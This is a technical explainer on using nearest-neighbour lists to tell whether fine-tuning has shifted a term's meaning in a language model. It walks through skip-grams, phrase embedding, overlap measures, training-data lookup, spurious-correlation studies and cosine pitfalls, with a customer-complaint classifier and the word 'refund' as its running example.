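The last step can explain a result that would otherwise look like a mistake. *Embedding Comparator* (Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan, 2019) describes a researcher who fine-tuned word vectors on film reviews and found that "generous" had unexpectedly become more negative. The training reviews contained phrases such as "I'm being generous giving this movie 2 stars", which explained the change.

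### Counting the phrases

"The refund for my order failed" has six words and five adjacent pairs. Skipping one word adds four pairs: "the … for", "refund … my", "for … order" and "my … failed". Skipping two adds "the … my", "refund … order" and "for … failed", which brings the total to 12. The most useful pair for the retailer, "refund … failed", is still missing because three words separate its parts.

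Krasnoshtan derives the count for phrases of any length. A phrase of *n* words with exactly *i* skipped words covers a stretch of *n* + *i* words, and a text of *L* words has *L* − *n* − *i* + 1 such stretches. The first and last words of the stretch must stay, so the skipped words come from the *n* + *i* − 2 in between. Adding up the cases from no skips to *k* skips gives

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n+i-2}{i}\,(L-n-i+1)$$

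where the bracket with two entries is the number of ways to choose the skipped words. For a message of 20 words, the formula gives these counts:

| Words in the phrase | Adjacent words only | Up to two words skipped | Any number skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 54 | 190 |
| 3 | 18 | 100 | 1,140 |
| 4 | 17 | 155 | 4,845 |
| 5 | 16 | 216 | 15,504 |

*Modeling Harmony with Skip-Grams* (2017), which looks for recurring patterns in music, uses the figures in the last column to show how quickly the number of patterns becomes unwieldy. *Multinomial Loss on Held-out Data for the Sparse Non-negative Matrix Language Model* (2015) recommends limiting the number of skipped words for the same reason. Without any limits, the total size of its skip-gram features grows with the fifth power of sentence length, so doubling the length of a sentence multiplies the total size by about 32.

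Even with at most two skips, 100,000 messages of 20 words contain 52.5 million phrases of two to five words, counting repeats. The model has to embed every distinct phrase that remains after step 3. The amount of computation limited early attempts. *Semantic Vector Machines* (2011) searched for the nearest neighbours of word pairs, but had to use a small dictionary because finding the closest phrase meant computing them all.

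Dropping rare phrases shortens the list, but it favours phrases with gaps. As *A Generalized Language Model as the Combination of Skipped n-grams* (2014) points out, a skip-gram collects the counts of all the n-grams that fit it. If "refund never arrived" occurs three times and "refund finally arrived" four times, a minimum count of five removes both but keeps "refund … arrived", which has a count of seven. That phrase covers both a complaint and its opposite, and readers can only discover this by looking at the messages.

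Whoever builds the list of phrases also has to decide whether "refund … arrived" counts as the same phrase when one word is skipped and when two are. Treating the two as one phrase gives larger counts and a shorter list, but it mixes more contexts.

### Embedding a phrase whose words are not adjacent

A simple way to embed a word is to give it to the model with no surrounding text. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this with RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. They put each word between the model's start and end tokens and averaged the vectors from the last layer. They did this for all 50,265 entries in the model's vocabulary, then ranked the entries by cosine similarity to a chosen word. The method also works for words that the model splits into several tokens.

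The maker can treat a skip-gram the same way by closing the gap, so that "refund … failed" becomes "refund failed". This takes only one model pass per distinct phrase. However, the result may be something no customer would write, and the model may represent it quite differently from the same words in a full message.

The alternative is to run the whole message through the model and average only the vectors at "refund" and "failed". If the phrase occurs in several messages, the maker averages again over the occurrences:

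$$e(p) = \frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{o \in O} \frac{1}{|o|} \sum_{t \in o} h_t^{\ell}$$

Here *O* is the set of occurrences of phrase *p*, each occurrence *o* is a set of token positions, and $h_t^{\ell}$ is the vector at position *t* in layer $\ell$. The formula leaves out the positions of the skipped words, but attention has already mixed information from them into the other vectors. The embedding of an occurrence of "refund … arrived" can therefore depend on whether the skipped word was "never" or "finally". Averaging over occurrences blurs that difference. The maker can instead keep each occurrence as a separate entry, but near-identical messages may then fill the top of the list.

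Embedding phrases in context takes much more work. Chew and colleagues note that an earlier study using this approach mined between 100,000 and a million sentences to represent just 2,005 words. Whichever method the maker chooses, "refund" needs to be embedded the same way as the phrases. Otherwise, some of the difference between them will come from whether they had a surrounding sentence.

Pooling turns several token vectors into one, and it can be done in several ways. *The CSO Classifier* (2021), a system that finds research topics in academic articles, uses fixed word2vec vectors. It looks up a phrase as a single entry if one exists and otherwise averages the vectors of its words. Averaging fixed vectors ignores word order, so "refund not parcel" and "parcel not refund" get the same result. A transformer avoids this problem because word order affects the vectors before they are averaged.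 But in a model that reads only from left to right, the vector at "refund" in "refund failed" contains no information from "failed". The last token's vector is a natural alternative to the average because it can draw on the whole phrase.

### Layers and heads in exBERT

The choice of layer can change the neighbours completely, as Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) show with an example in *ExBERT*. Their tool, exBERT, combines an attention view with a search of a reference corpus. The user types a sentence, looks at the attention weights, and selects a token. The tool then lists the 50 corpus tokens with the most similar embeddings, each in its original sentence, and counts their parts of speech and grammatical roles.

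Hoover and colleagues used a sentence about a girl who went to a pub "to escape the din of her city". They replaced "escape" with BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word, so any information about the missing word had to come from the rest of the sentence. The corpus was the text of *The Wizard of Oz*.

At layer 1, the masked token's nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation marks and determiners such as "the". A few verbs appeared at layer 5, and by layer 6 the matches clearly indicated a verb. At the last layer, BERT's predictions for the gap included "pass", "see", "hear" and "breathe". Searching only layer 1 would have suggested that BERT could not predict what kind of word was missing.

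exBERT can also search by attention head. For this it joins the scaled outputs of all the heads in a layer into one long vector, sets the heads that the user hasn't selected to zero, and looks for corpus tokens with similar vectors. At layer 5, where the ordinary search had found only a few verbs, the search by head already matched mostly verbs. In 18 of the 50 matches, the heads' strongest attention went to the verb's direct object, which is the role that "din" has in the example.

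To find the heads responsible, Hoover and colleagues selected the six that gave the most attention to "din". These mostly matched cases where the attended word was the object of a preposition instead. A different pair of heads, only one of which was among the six, found direct objects but confused them with determiners. Looking at attention alone would have suggested the wrong heads. The example covers one sentence and one novel, so we can't tell from it how often that happens, but it is a good reason to use the two views together.

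exBERT removes special tokens such as the separator from the corpus so that every match is a word people can interpret, but this means a user can't see when a token's true nearest neighbour is a separator. It also retrieves single tokens rather than phrases. The retailer would have to add n-grams and skip-grams, and run the search on both the base and the fine-tuned model.

### Choosing the corpus and the number of results

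A search can return only what the corpus contains. In the exBERT example, every neighbour had to come from a children's novel published in 1900. If the retailer's reference messages never mention tax refunds, the list for "refund" can't show whether the model separates tax refunds from refunds for shoes. New messages are a better guide than training messages to how the model will represent future ones, because it has already learned from the training messages. Deliberately adding difficult cases, such as near misses and negations, makes the corpus more informative.

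The number of results is chosen partly for convenience. exBERT displays 50, and Chew and colleagues used 100 for their measurements. *The CSO Classifier* takes at most ten and also requires a cosine similarity above 0.7. Without a threshold, the list is filled even when nothing in the corpus is much like the term. A threshold prevents this but can leave the list empty, and the same score may indicate different degrees of similarity in different models.

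### Comparing the base and fine-tuned lists

Suppose the maker retrieves the top five phrases for "refund" from both models, using the same corpus and settings, and gets these hypothetical results:

| Rank | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reimbursement | money back |
| 2 | money back | reimbursement |
| 3 | repayment | worst company ever |
| 4 | credit note | still … waiting |
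| 5 | return … payment | never … again |

The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of phrases in both lists divided by the number of different phrases in the two lists together:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The lists share two phrases and contain eight distinct phrases in total, so the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. The overlap ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for lists with the same contents. Values in between can look low. For example, two lists of 50 that have 25 phrases in common have an overlap of only 25/75, or 0.33.

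The overlap depends heavily on how many phrases the maker keeps from each list. With only the first phrase from each, it is 0. With the first two it is 1, and with all five it falls to 0.25. Boggust and colleagues use 50 neighbours by default but let the user change the number. They compared word vectors from English books of the 1900s and the 1990s. "Les" kept the same few French neighbours, a similarity that showed up only in short lists, while the names of days and months kept many of their neighbours in longer lists. It makes sense to report the overlap at several list lengths.

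Jaccard overlap also ignores order, so the swap at the top of the two lists doesn't count as a change. *embComp* (2019), another program for comparing embeddings, shows the lists one above the other and colours each neighbour by its rank in the other list, or grey if it is missing from that list. The colours are a useful addition when the lists contain the same phrases in a very different order.

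Comparing lists works even if the two models' vectors have different lengths or aren't comparable with each other, because each similarity is between vectors from the same model. It also takes little enough computation to repeat for every word. When Boggust and colleagues interviewed 13 people who worked with embeddings, 11 said that they compared the neighbours of selected items, and many worried that their selection was unprincipled. The program therefore calculates the overlap for the whole vocabulary and puts the most and least changed words first. The retailer could do the same to see whether "refund" changed more than most words, including control words like "weekend". A low overlap doesn't by itself show that the term's meaning has drifted.

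### Looking up exact phrases in the training text

Similarity search uses the model's embeddings, so it shows how the model represents phrases. Exact lookup doesn't use the model and finds each occurrence of a phrase in a body of text. If the retailer finds that 970 of the 1,000 training messages with "refund" have the label "refund owed", a model trained on them could rely on the word alone, but lookup can't show whether the classifier does.

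For a few thousand messages, an ordinary text search is enough. A base model's training data can run to trillions of tokens, and storing a count for every phrase soon becomes impractical. According to Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, a table of all five-token phrases in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes, and the size grows almost exponentially with phrase length. Their search engine, infini-gram, uses a suffix array instead. This is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "the refund for my order failed", the order is:

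- failed
- for my order failed
- my order failed
- order failed
- refund for my order failed
- the refund for my order failed

All occurrences of a phrase, however long, are next to each other in such a list. The engine only has to find the first and the last, and the distance between them gives the count. On the corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

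As of June 2026, infini-gram's public service could search the full training data of three OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens each. OLMo is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also publishes their training data. The service also offers a rough equivalent of skip-grams: a query such as "refund AND failed" finds the two terms within 100 tokens of each other, or within another distance up to 1,000 (infini-gram, *API Endpoint*). If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the engine estimates from a sample and can return zero for words that do occur together. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended exact search to 46 terabytes of text with a compressed index less than half that size, although searches take longer.

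OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies the same technique to a model's answers. It finds the longest passages of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps those made up of the least common tokens, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping passages and ranks the documents by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens. According to the blogger Simon Willison, Ai2 made OLMoTrace available for the newer Olmo 3 models in November 2025.

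Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the text into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

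*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches for phrases in word order but allows similar words, insertions and deletions. It gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of 0.62, close to the 0.63 between "gold" and "bronze", because the worst-matching pair counts most. Nearly all searches of 1.4 trillion tokens finished within 0.3 seconds. For English, the similarities come from ready-made word vectors, so the retailer would get the same results before and after fine-tuning. The method is a better way to search the data, but it doesn't check what the classifier has learned.

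A match in the training data also doesn't prove that the matching document influenced the model, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading OLMoTrace's results that way. Testing for influence takes a different experiment. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes one in which researchers estimated how much each of about 5.68 million training documents affected Olmo 3's answers to test questions. They then made the model unlearn the most influential documents in the literature category. Its score on a test of social reasoning fell further than when they removed random documents from the same category.

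## What do changed neighbours show about a term's meaning?

Some changes in a term's neighbours are the intended result of fine-tuning. In the film-review vectors that Boggust and colleagues compared, "bore" was closest to "carrying" and "containing" before fine-tuning and to "boredom", "boring" and "dull" afterwards, which suits the way reviewers use it. Other changes are more doubtful. "Redeeming" turned negative, probably because reviewers complain of films with "no redeeming qualities", and "7" moved towards positive adjectives because reviewers score films numerically. A model built on these vectors could misjudge a review that praises a redeeming performance or mentions that 7 people walked out.

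In all three cases a word moved towards opinion words, so the neighbour lists alone don't show which change is useful and which are risky. It helps to know what in the training data caused the move and whether the model now makes mistakes because of it.

### An experiment with "movie", "book" and "people"

In 2023, Chew and colleagues created the fault on purpose. They took 50,000 Amazon reviews, labelled positive or negative, and 50,000 online comments from the Jigsaw collection, labelled toxic if more than half of the annotators judged them toxic. They then filtered the training data so that every remaining review with the word "book" was positive, every one with "movie" was negative, and every remaining comment with "people" was toxic. For comparison, they drew random samples of the same size from the original data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on each set and retrieved the neighbours of the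 three words from the last layer.

| Term | Label it always had | Some neighbours in the base model | Some neighbours after biased training |
|---|---|---|---|
| movie | negative | film, music, picture, production | flawed, disappointing, fooled, wasted |
| book | positive | store, library, material, cook | perfect, remarkable, benefited, reassured |
| people | toxic | women, person, group, citizens | stupidity, idiots, hypocrisy, coward |

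The researchers chose "book" and "movie" partly because the two words were close together in the base model. After training, they were in opposite groups. They also separated, but less strongly, when only 80 or 90 per cent of the texts containing each word had the label chosen for it.

The base lists don't reflect meaning perfectly either. The neighbours of "book" also included "meat" and "coal", and "cook" may be there because of its spelling. But they did include words about the right subject, while the published lists from after training include none.

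### The spurious score

To measure the change, Chew and colleagues defined a spurious score for each word:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|f^*(N_i^{\text{base}}) - f^*(N_i^{\text{tuned}})\right|$$

Here $N_i^{\text{base}}$ and $N_i^{\text{tuned}}$ are the word's *i*-th nearest neighbours in the two models, and *K* is 100. The reference classifier $f^*$, the RoBERTa trained on the unbiased sample, takes a single word and returns the probability of one of the two labels, for example "positive". The score is therefore the average change in how positive the neighbours are.

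Suppose *K* is 2, and the reference classifier gives "film" a probability of 0.60 and "music" 0.70. After fine-tuning, "flawed" and "wasted" replace them, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10. The differences are 0.55 and 0.60, so the score is their average, 0.575, or 57.5 percentage points. The published scores must be in percentage points, since a probability can't change by more than 1.

| Training data | "movie" | "people" | "film" |
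|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 67.4 | 28.72 | 0.03 |
| Unbiased | 0.09 | 2.79 | 0.03 |

The word "film" makes this experiment convincing, because it means nearly the same as "movie" but the researchers hadn't tied it to a label. Its score was 0.03 with either training set, so the biased training didn't move every word, or even every word about cinema. The low score for "movie" after unbiased training also shows that learning to judge sentiment wasn't enough to move that word.

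The score only detects changes that affect the label. If the neighbours of "refund" changed from "reimbursement" to "parcel", and the reference classifier labelled both neutral, the score would be near zero even though the meaning had shifted. The score also compares neighbours rank by rank, so a list with strongly positive and strongly negative words can get a high score just because their order changed. The retailer would also have to adapt the formula to four labels and use a reference classifier that doesn't share the bias.

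### Does keeping the neighbours in place help?

A change in a term's neighbours matters most if the classifier makes more mistakes. Chew and colleagues measured accuracy on test data with the same bias as the training data, and on unbiased test texts that each contained at least one of the manipulated words. A classifier trained with standard fine-tuning did little better than guessing on the unbiased texts.

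They also tried four ways of keeping the model close to its base version, which they called NFL, for "doN't Forget your Language". One penalises changes in the tokens' embeddings, measured by cosine distance, and another penalises squared changes in the model's parameters. The other two freeze the base model. One of these trains only the classifier on top of it, and the other, prompt-tuning, also trains some extra input vectors.

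| Method | Score for "movie" | Amazon, accuracy on biased → unbiased texts | Jigsaw, accuracy on biased → unbiased texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 67.4 | 95.7 → 53.3 | 86.5 → 50.3 |
| Frozen model | 0 | 89.5 → 77.3 | 75.3 → 70.3 |
| Penalty on embeddings | 2.28 | 92.9 → 85.7 | 78.9 → 73.4 |
| Penalty on parameters | 4.83 | 95.3 → 91.3 | 84.8 → 80.9 |
| Prompt-tuning | 0 | 94.2 → 92.9 | 82.5 → 78.2 |
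| Standard, unbiased training data | 0.09 | 94.8 → 95.6 | 85.2 → 82.2 |

All four methods kept the neighbours roughly the same and greatly improved accuracy on the unbiased texts, but a lower score didn't always go with better accuracy. The frozen model's neighbours can't change, yet its accuracy on Amazon fell by 12.2 points between the biased and the unbiased texts, compared with 4.0 points under the penalty on parameters. Stable neighbours therefore don't rule out a learned shortcut, because a classifier on top of a frozen model can still learn to associate the unchanged vector for "movie" with negative reviews.

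Another comparison in the same study suggests that the moved words had lost less meaning than their changed neighbours would indicate. The researchers kept the embeddings of the model with the distorted neighbourhoods and retrained only its final classifier on unbiased data. Accuracy on the unbiased Amazon texts rose from 53.3 to 88.9 per cent, and to 83.1 per cent with only a twentieth of that data. Most of the information needed to judge the reviews was still there, so Chew and colleagues' claim that "book" and "movie" lose their meaning during fine-tuning seems too strong. The retrained model still scored almost 7 points below the one trained on unbiased data throughout, so fine-tuning may have done some damage.

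### Words tied to a label by accident

Such links also occur in real training data that nobody has filtered to create them. In SST2, a set of film reviews, 92 per cent of the examples containing "spielberg" had the same label. The word's neighbours in the base model were mostly words with similar spelling, such as "spiegel", "goldberg" and "iceberg", and after fine-tuning they included "exquisite" and "remarkable". When the model was fine-tuned on the Jigsaw comments, the neighbours of "Canada" changed from "Spain" and "Australia" to "hypocrisy" and "stupid", and those of "black" changed from other colours to insults and the names of groups of people.

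Chew and colleagues then ranked the whole vocabulary by spurious score to find such words automatically. They had no unbiased data to train a reference classifier, so they used the fine-tuned model itself, which may share the bias they were trying to detect. Three annotators judged whether each top-ranked word had a causal relation to the label. By majority vote, 50 to 60 per cent of the top ten words in each dataset were spurious, as were 40 to 53 per cent of the top fifty. On SST2, an earlier method that needs several datasets reached 40 per cent for the top ten and 32 per cent for the top fifty.

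About half the flagged words were therefore false alarms, and the other half is open to dispute. The annotators accepted "not" as spurious in film reviews, although it reverses the verdict in "not good". They also judged only the words, and the study didn't test the model by replacing "Canada" with "Norway" in a comment to see whether the label changed. The ranking therefore lists words that the model may be using as spurious cues.

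Accidental links remain a problem for newer models. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three training methods on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents. Raising the degree of spurious correlation in the training data from 10 to 90 per cent often, but not always, made the models worse. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that developers usually don't know in advance what form an accidental link will take, and that deleting a suspect feature from a model can remove information the task needs. The retailer would have this problem with "refund", which is a useful clue but a bad rule on its own.

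### Whole groups of words that follow the labels

Changes like these affect more than a few words. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, fine-tuned BERT and two related models, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT, on sentiment, on hate speech, and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each layer, they took the embeddings of all the words in a training set, each in its own sentence, and grouped them by similarity into 600 clusters. They called a cluster positive if at least 95 per cent of its members came from sentences labelled positive, and defined negative and toxic clusters similarly.

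The base models had only neutral clusters. After fine-tuning on sentiment or hate speech, many clusters in the upper layers matched the labels, while the lower layers kept more of the base model's general groupings. In BERT's final layers, fewer than 5 per cent of clusters still corresponded to a part of speech, such as past-tense verbs. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT to identify parts of speech, more than 80 per cent did. The upper layers evidently reorganise around the labels used in training.

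One exception was ALBERT, which uses the same parameters in every layer and whose clusters began to follow the labels at layer 3. Another was the sentence-comparison task, where no such clusters appeared, perhaps because its labels depend more on the relation between two sentences than on single words. Durrani and colleagues also suggest that their method may have missed the phrases that matter in this task, since it groups only words. That is a good reason to retrieve phrases as well for a classifier that depends on "money back" or "never arrived".

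They then tested whether the clusters were related to the models' decisions by putting a word from a positive cluster in front of a sentence the model had labelled negative, or the reverse. Words from the five most effective clusters changed BERT's label in 41 to 45 per cent of cases and ALBERT's in 69 to 77 per cent. On hate speech, the added words changed ALBERT's label from harmless to toxic in up to 91.5 per cent of cases, but never from toxic to harmless.

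This is stronger evidence than a list of neighbours because it involves the model's output. But the experiment didn't test words from neutral clusters for comparison, so it doesn't show how often any stray word at the start would have changed the answer. Some of the words were presumably insults or praise, which a model ought to respond to, even if it gives them too much weight.

### Isn't a classifier supposed to group words by label?

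Changed neighbours are not necessarily a sign of damage. A classifier has to separate its labels somewhere, and it does so in the last layer. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) describes the extreme case, neural collapse, in which long training draws the last-layer vectors of all examples with the same label towards a single average. If "movie" ends up beside "flawed", that may reflect what the model learned about the label, and it doesn't show that the model has forgotten what a movie is.

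The objection is stronger because Chew and colleagues embedded each word by itself, as if it were a complete review. The last-layer vector for "movie" is then close to what the classifier would use to label a one-word review, and its neighbours are likely to be other words that the classifier would label the same way.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, measured this kind of grouping directly. They divided the embeddings into as few non-overlapping clusters as they could find, with only one label in each. For a very small BERT model that identified parts of speech, fine-tuning reduced the number of clusters from 3,936 to 20. Larger models often had one cluster per label before fine-tuning, which moved these clusters further apart even though they were already separate. But the labels largely kept their relative positions. In the upper layers, the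 distances between labels before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5.

Grouping by label can also leave finer distinctions intact. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, trained an image classifier on ten kinds of pictures but merged the labels into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs. The last-layer vectors gathered into five groups, but each group contained two smaller ones. By separating these, the researchers recovered the original ten kinds with 93 per cent accuracy. A tax refund and a refund for shoes are much more alike than aeroplanes and dogs, so they may not stay separate as easily.

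So the objection is largely right about lists from the last layer, but neighbours can still be useful because the retailer can look for changes that label grouping doesn't explain.

It makes sense to check the earlier layers first. Zhou and Srikumar found that the labels moved far less there. In one plot of these movements, the range was about 4 to 6 units in layer 2 and 20 to 25 in layer 12. If "refund" is still near "reimbursement" in the middle layers and only joins "worst company ever" at the end, the model probably still represents the ordinary meaning. If the money-related neighbours have gone from the middle layers too, the change is harder to dismiss. The right layer to check depends on the model, as ALBERT shows.

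Control words help show whether a term moved for a good reason. "Reimbursement" should move with "refund", since customers use both to ask for money, but "weekend" should not. If an employee's name moves with them, the classifier may have learned an accidental link. In the Amazon experiment, "film" and "movie" should have had similar scores, and the gap between them was the clearest sign of a fault.

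Accuracy on held-out texts shows whether a change in neighbours does harm, provided that the texts don't repeat the bias in the training data. Zhou and Srikumar found some harm when they fine-tuned BERT to identify parts of speech, a task that gives all prepositions the same label. They then trained a new classifier on the fine-tuned embeddings to tell the prepositions' functions apart. The distance to the nearest neighbour had shrunk for all 40 functions, and accuracy was 83.24 per cent, down from 87.75 with the base model's embeddings. Fine-tuning had blurred distinctions that weren't needed to predict its labels, but most of the information survived. Training a complaint classifier with only four labels may similarly blur the difference between "voucher" and "cash refund", and the retailer will notice only if a later task depends on it.

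### Drift in newer language models

The models discussed so far are classifiers, and small by present standards. Models that generate text have no final layer that assigns one of four labels, so label grouping can't explain every change in their neighbourhoods. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied a related fault in such models, mainly Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on new facts made the models give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. Accuracy on known facts that weren't in the training data fell about 15 points from its peak.

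To find the cause, the researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They then tracked the vectors, at layer 14 of 28, of real places that weren't in the training data. Drift was 1 minus the cosine similarity between a place's vectors before and after training, averaged over places. A drift of 11 per cent therefore means an average similarity of 0.89, not that the model lost 11 per cent of the meaning.

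They also measured whether the places had moved relative to one another:

$$\text{NS} = \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{x,x' \in S}\left|\cos(h_x, h_{x'}) - \cos(h_x^{\text{base}}, h_{x'}^{\text{base}})\right|$$

Here *S* is a sample of the real places and $h_x$ is the vector of place *x*. The result is 0 if all the similarities stay the same, however far the places have moved as a group. Unlike the overlap between two lists of neighbours, the result doesn't depend on how many neighbours each list includes.

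| Training on 10,000 invented places | Drift | Change in neighbourhood structure | Loss of accuracy on known places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic names, standard training | about 11% | about 0.07 | about 10 points |
| Realistic names, self-distillation | about 5% | about 0.02 | about 3 points |
| Random identifiers, standard training | about 5% | not reported | about 2 points |

Self-distillation penalises the model when its predictions depart from those of a copy saved early in training. It reduced both forgetting and drift, and the model still learned the new places. The remaining 5 per cent drift did little harm. It appeared in all three conditions within the first pass through the data, as the model learned the form of the task. Some drift is therefore normal, and the retailer should compare any drift figure for "refund" with one from the control copy trained on irrelevant labels.

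The extra drift seems to come from interference between similar names. The researchers made two further sets of names by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with random ones. The model forgot more when a set more closely resembled real places in the base model, losing 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points across the four sets, from least to most similar. With a million realistic names the loss reached 39 points, but with a million random identifiers it was never more than 4. These results suggest checking a core term's close neighbours as well as the term itself. If the retailer teaches a model many new facts about "store credit", the model's handling of "refund" could suffer even if no training message mentions refunds.

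A penalty on parameter changes worked well for Chew and colleagues but hardly helped Kaplan and colleagues. When they made it as strong as the self-distillation penalty, forgetting stayed near 10 points, and a stronger one stopped the model from learning the new places. The results probably differ because the Amazon classifier did better by not learning something, whereas Qwen had to learn the new facts without disturbing the old ones.

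A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact, either. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on old facts fell from nearly 100 to about 10 per cent within 150 training steps. When the researchers retrained the model on half of the old facts, it could again recall the other half, which would be very unlikely if it had lost them.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that training on new facts first pushed the vectors for all the old facts in one common direction. This hid the old facts from the part of the model that produces answers, but left the vectors' positions relative to one another mostly intact. In a transformer trained on invented biographies, subtracting the common shift prevented the collapse in recall. Separate changes to the vectors for individual facts built up more slowly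 and caused the lasting loss. For a core term, then, a changed position among its neighbours is more worrying than a large movement that they all share.

### Large movements with no clear benefit

A large movement in word vectors can mean little. Sundaram and Berleant (2026), in *Distilled Rapid Embedding Transfer (DRET)*, replaced the word vectors of DistilBERT, a small general model, with vectors from larger biomedical models. They wanted to make it better at finding the patients, treatments and outcomes in clinical trial reports. The medical terms moved very far, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.137 between their old and new vectors. But the silhouette score, which measures how well points fall into separate clusters on a scale from −1 to 1, dropped from 0.0265 to 0.0105. Both scores are so close to 0 that there were hardly any clusters even before the replacement.

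The low similarity is weak evidence that the term's meaning changed, because the vectors came from separately trained models, which can use different coordinates for the same relations between words. A term could keep all its neighbours and still have a similarity near 0 with its old vector. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the existing vectors and changes them gradually, so we can't use these figures to predict how far "refund" should move.

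Sundaram and Berleant decline to treat the silhouette score as evidence of better clustering and rely instead on the model's performance, where the results are mixed. Balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight, was 0.724 for the version that only replaced the vectors and 0.756 for plain DistilBERT. A later version reached 0.815, but it also used a training objective that gave more weight to rare categories, so the improvement may not come from the new vectors.

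### Telling specialisation from drift

For the complaint classifier, different changes to "refund" would produce different neighbours. The hypothetical examples below assume neighbour lists from a middle layer, where grouping by label is less likely to hide other patterns. Real lists may mix several patterns, so the last column describes the behaviour on held-out messages that would support each reading.

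| Change | Neighbours of "refund" after fine-tuning | Behaviour on held-out messages |
|---|---|---|
| Useful specialisation | "money back" and "credit to my card" move closer, and "tax rebate" moves away | The model recognises demands in any wording and isn't misled by tax refunds |
| Loss of meaning | "disgraceful", "never again" and "worst company ever" replace almost every phrase about money | The model labels nearly any message with the word "refund owed", including questions and negations |
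| Widened boundary | "money back" and "reimbursement" stay, but "worst company ever" joins them | The model also labels furious messages "refund owed" when nobody has asked for money |
| Narrowed boundary | Almost every neighbour contains the word "refund", and "money back" has dropped out | The model recognises "I want a refund" but misses "I'm still waiting for my money back" |

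## When do lists of neighbours mislead?

A phrase can appear in the list of neighbours for "refund" for reasons that have little to do with its meaning. The last layer groups words by label, so words that merely predict the same answer end up close together. The cosine formula, the randomness of training and the choice of texts can also produce misleading neighbours, and most of these problems are easy to fix.

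### A few large dimensions

Two vectors can seem nearly identical just because they share one large number. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100 and each has length √101, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. Without the first entry, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity is 0.

Language models have the same problem. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the similarity of randomly chosen words in several models. In GPT-2 it averaged about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and was close to 1 in the last layer. If random words average 0.99, a similarity of 0.95 between "refund" and "reimbursement" means they are less alike than the average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts each layer's average from the similarities measured in that layer. This makes a single value easier to interpret, but it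 lowers every similarity in the layer by the same amount, so the list of neighbours stays the same.

To find the cause, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split cosine similarity into one contribution per dimension:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

In the example above, the first dimension contributes 0.99 and the others contribute nothing. In layer 11 of BERT, one dimension out of 768 contributed 88 per cent of the average similarity between random tokens. In two layers of XLNet, another transformer, one dimension contributed at least 99 per cent.

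A dimension that is large but constant would raise all similarities without changing their order much. So Timkey and van Schijndel also removed the largest dimensions and checked how well the new similarities predicted the old ones. A value of 1 in this table means the new similarities predicted the old ones perfectly, and 0 means they didn't predict them at all.

| Model and layer | One dimension removed | Three removed |
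|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In BERT and XLNet, removing a single dimension almost completely changed which tokens counted as similar. Yet setting the dimensions that dominated similarity to zero in GPT-2 or XLNet changed the models' predictions very little. The values of these dimensions depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text. In most layers of GPT-2, the average similarity between tokens in first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. A search for "Refund" at the start of a message might therefore return the first words of other messages.

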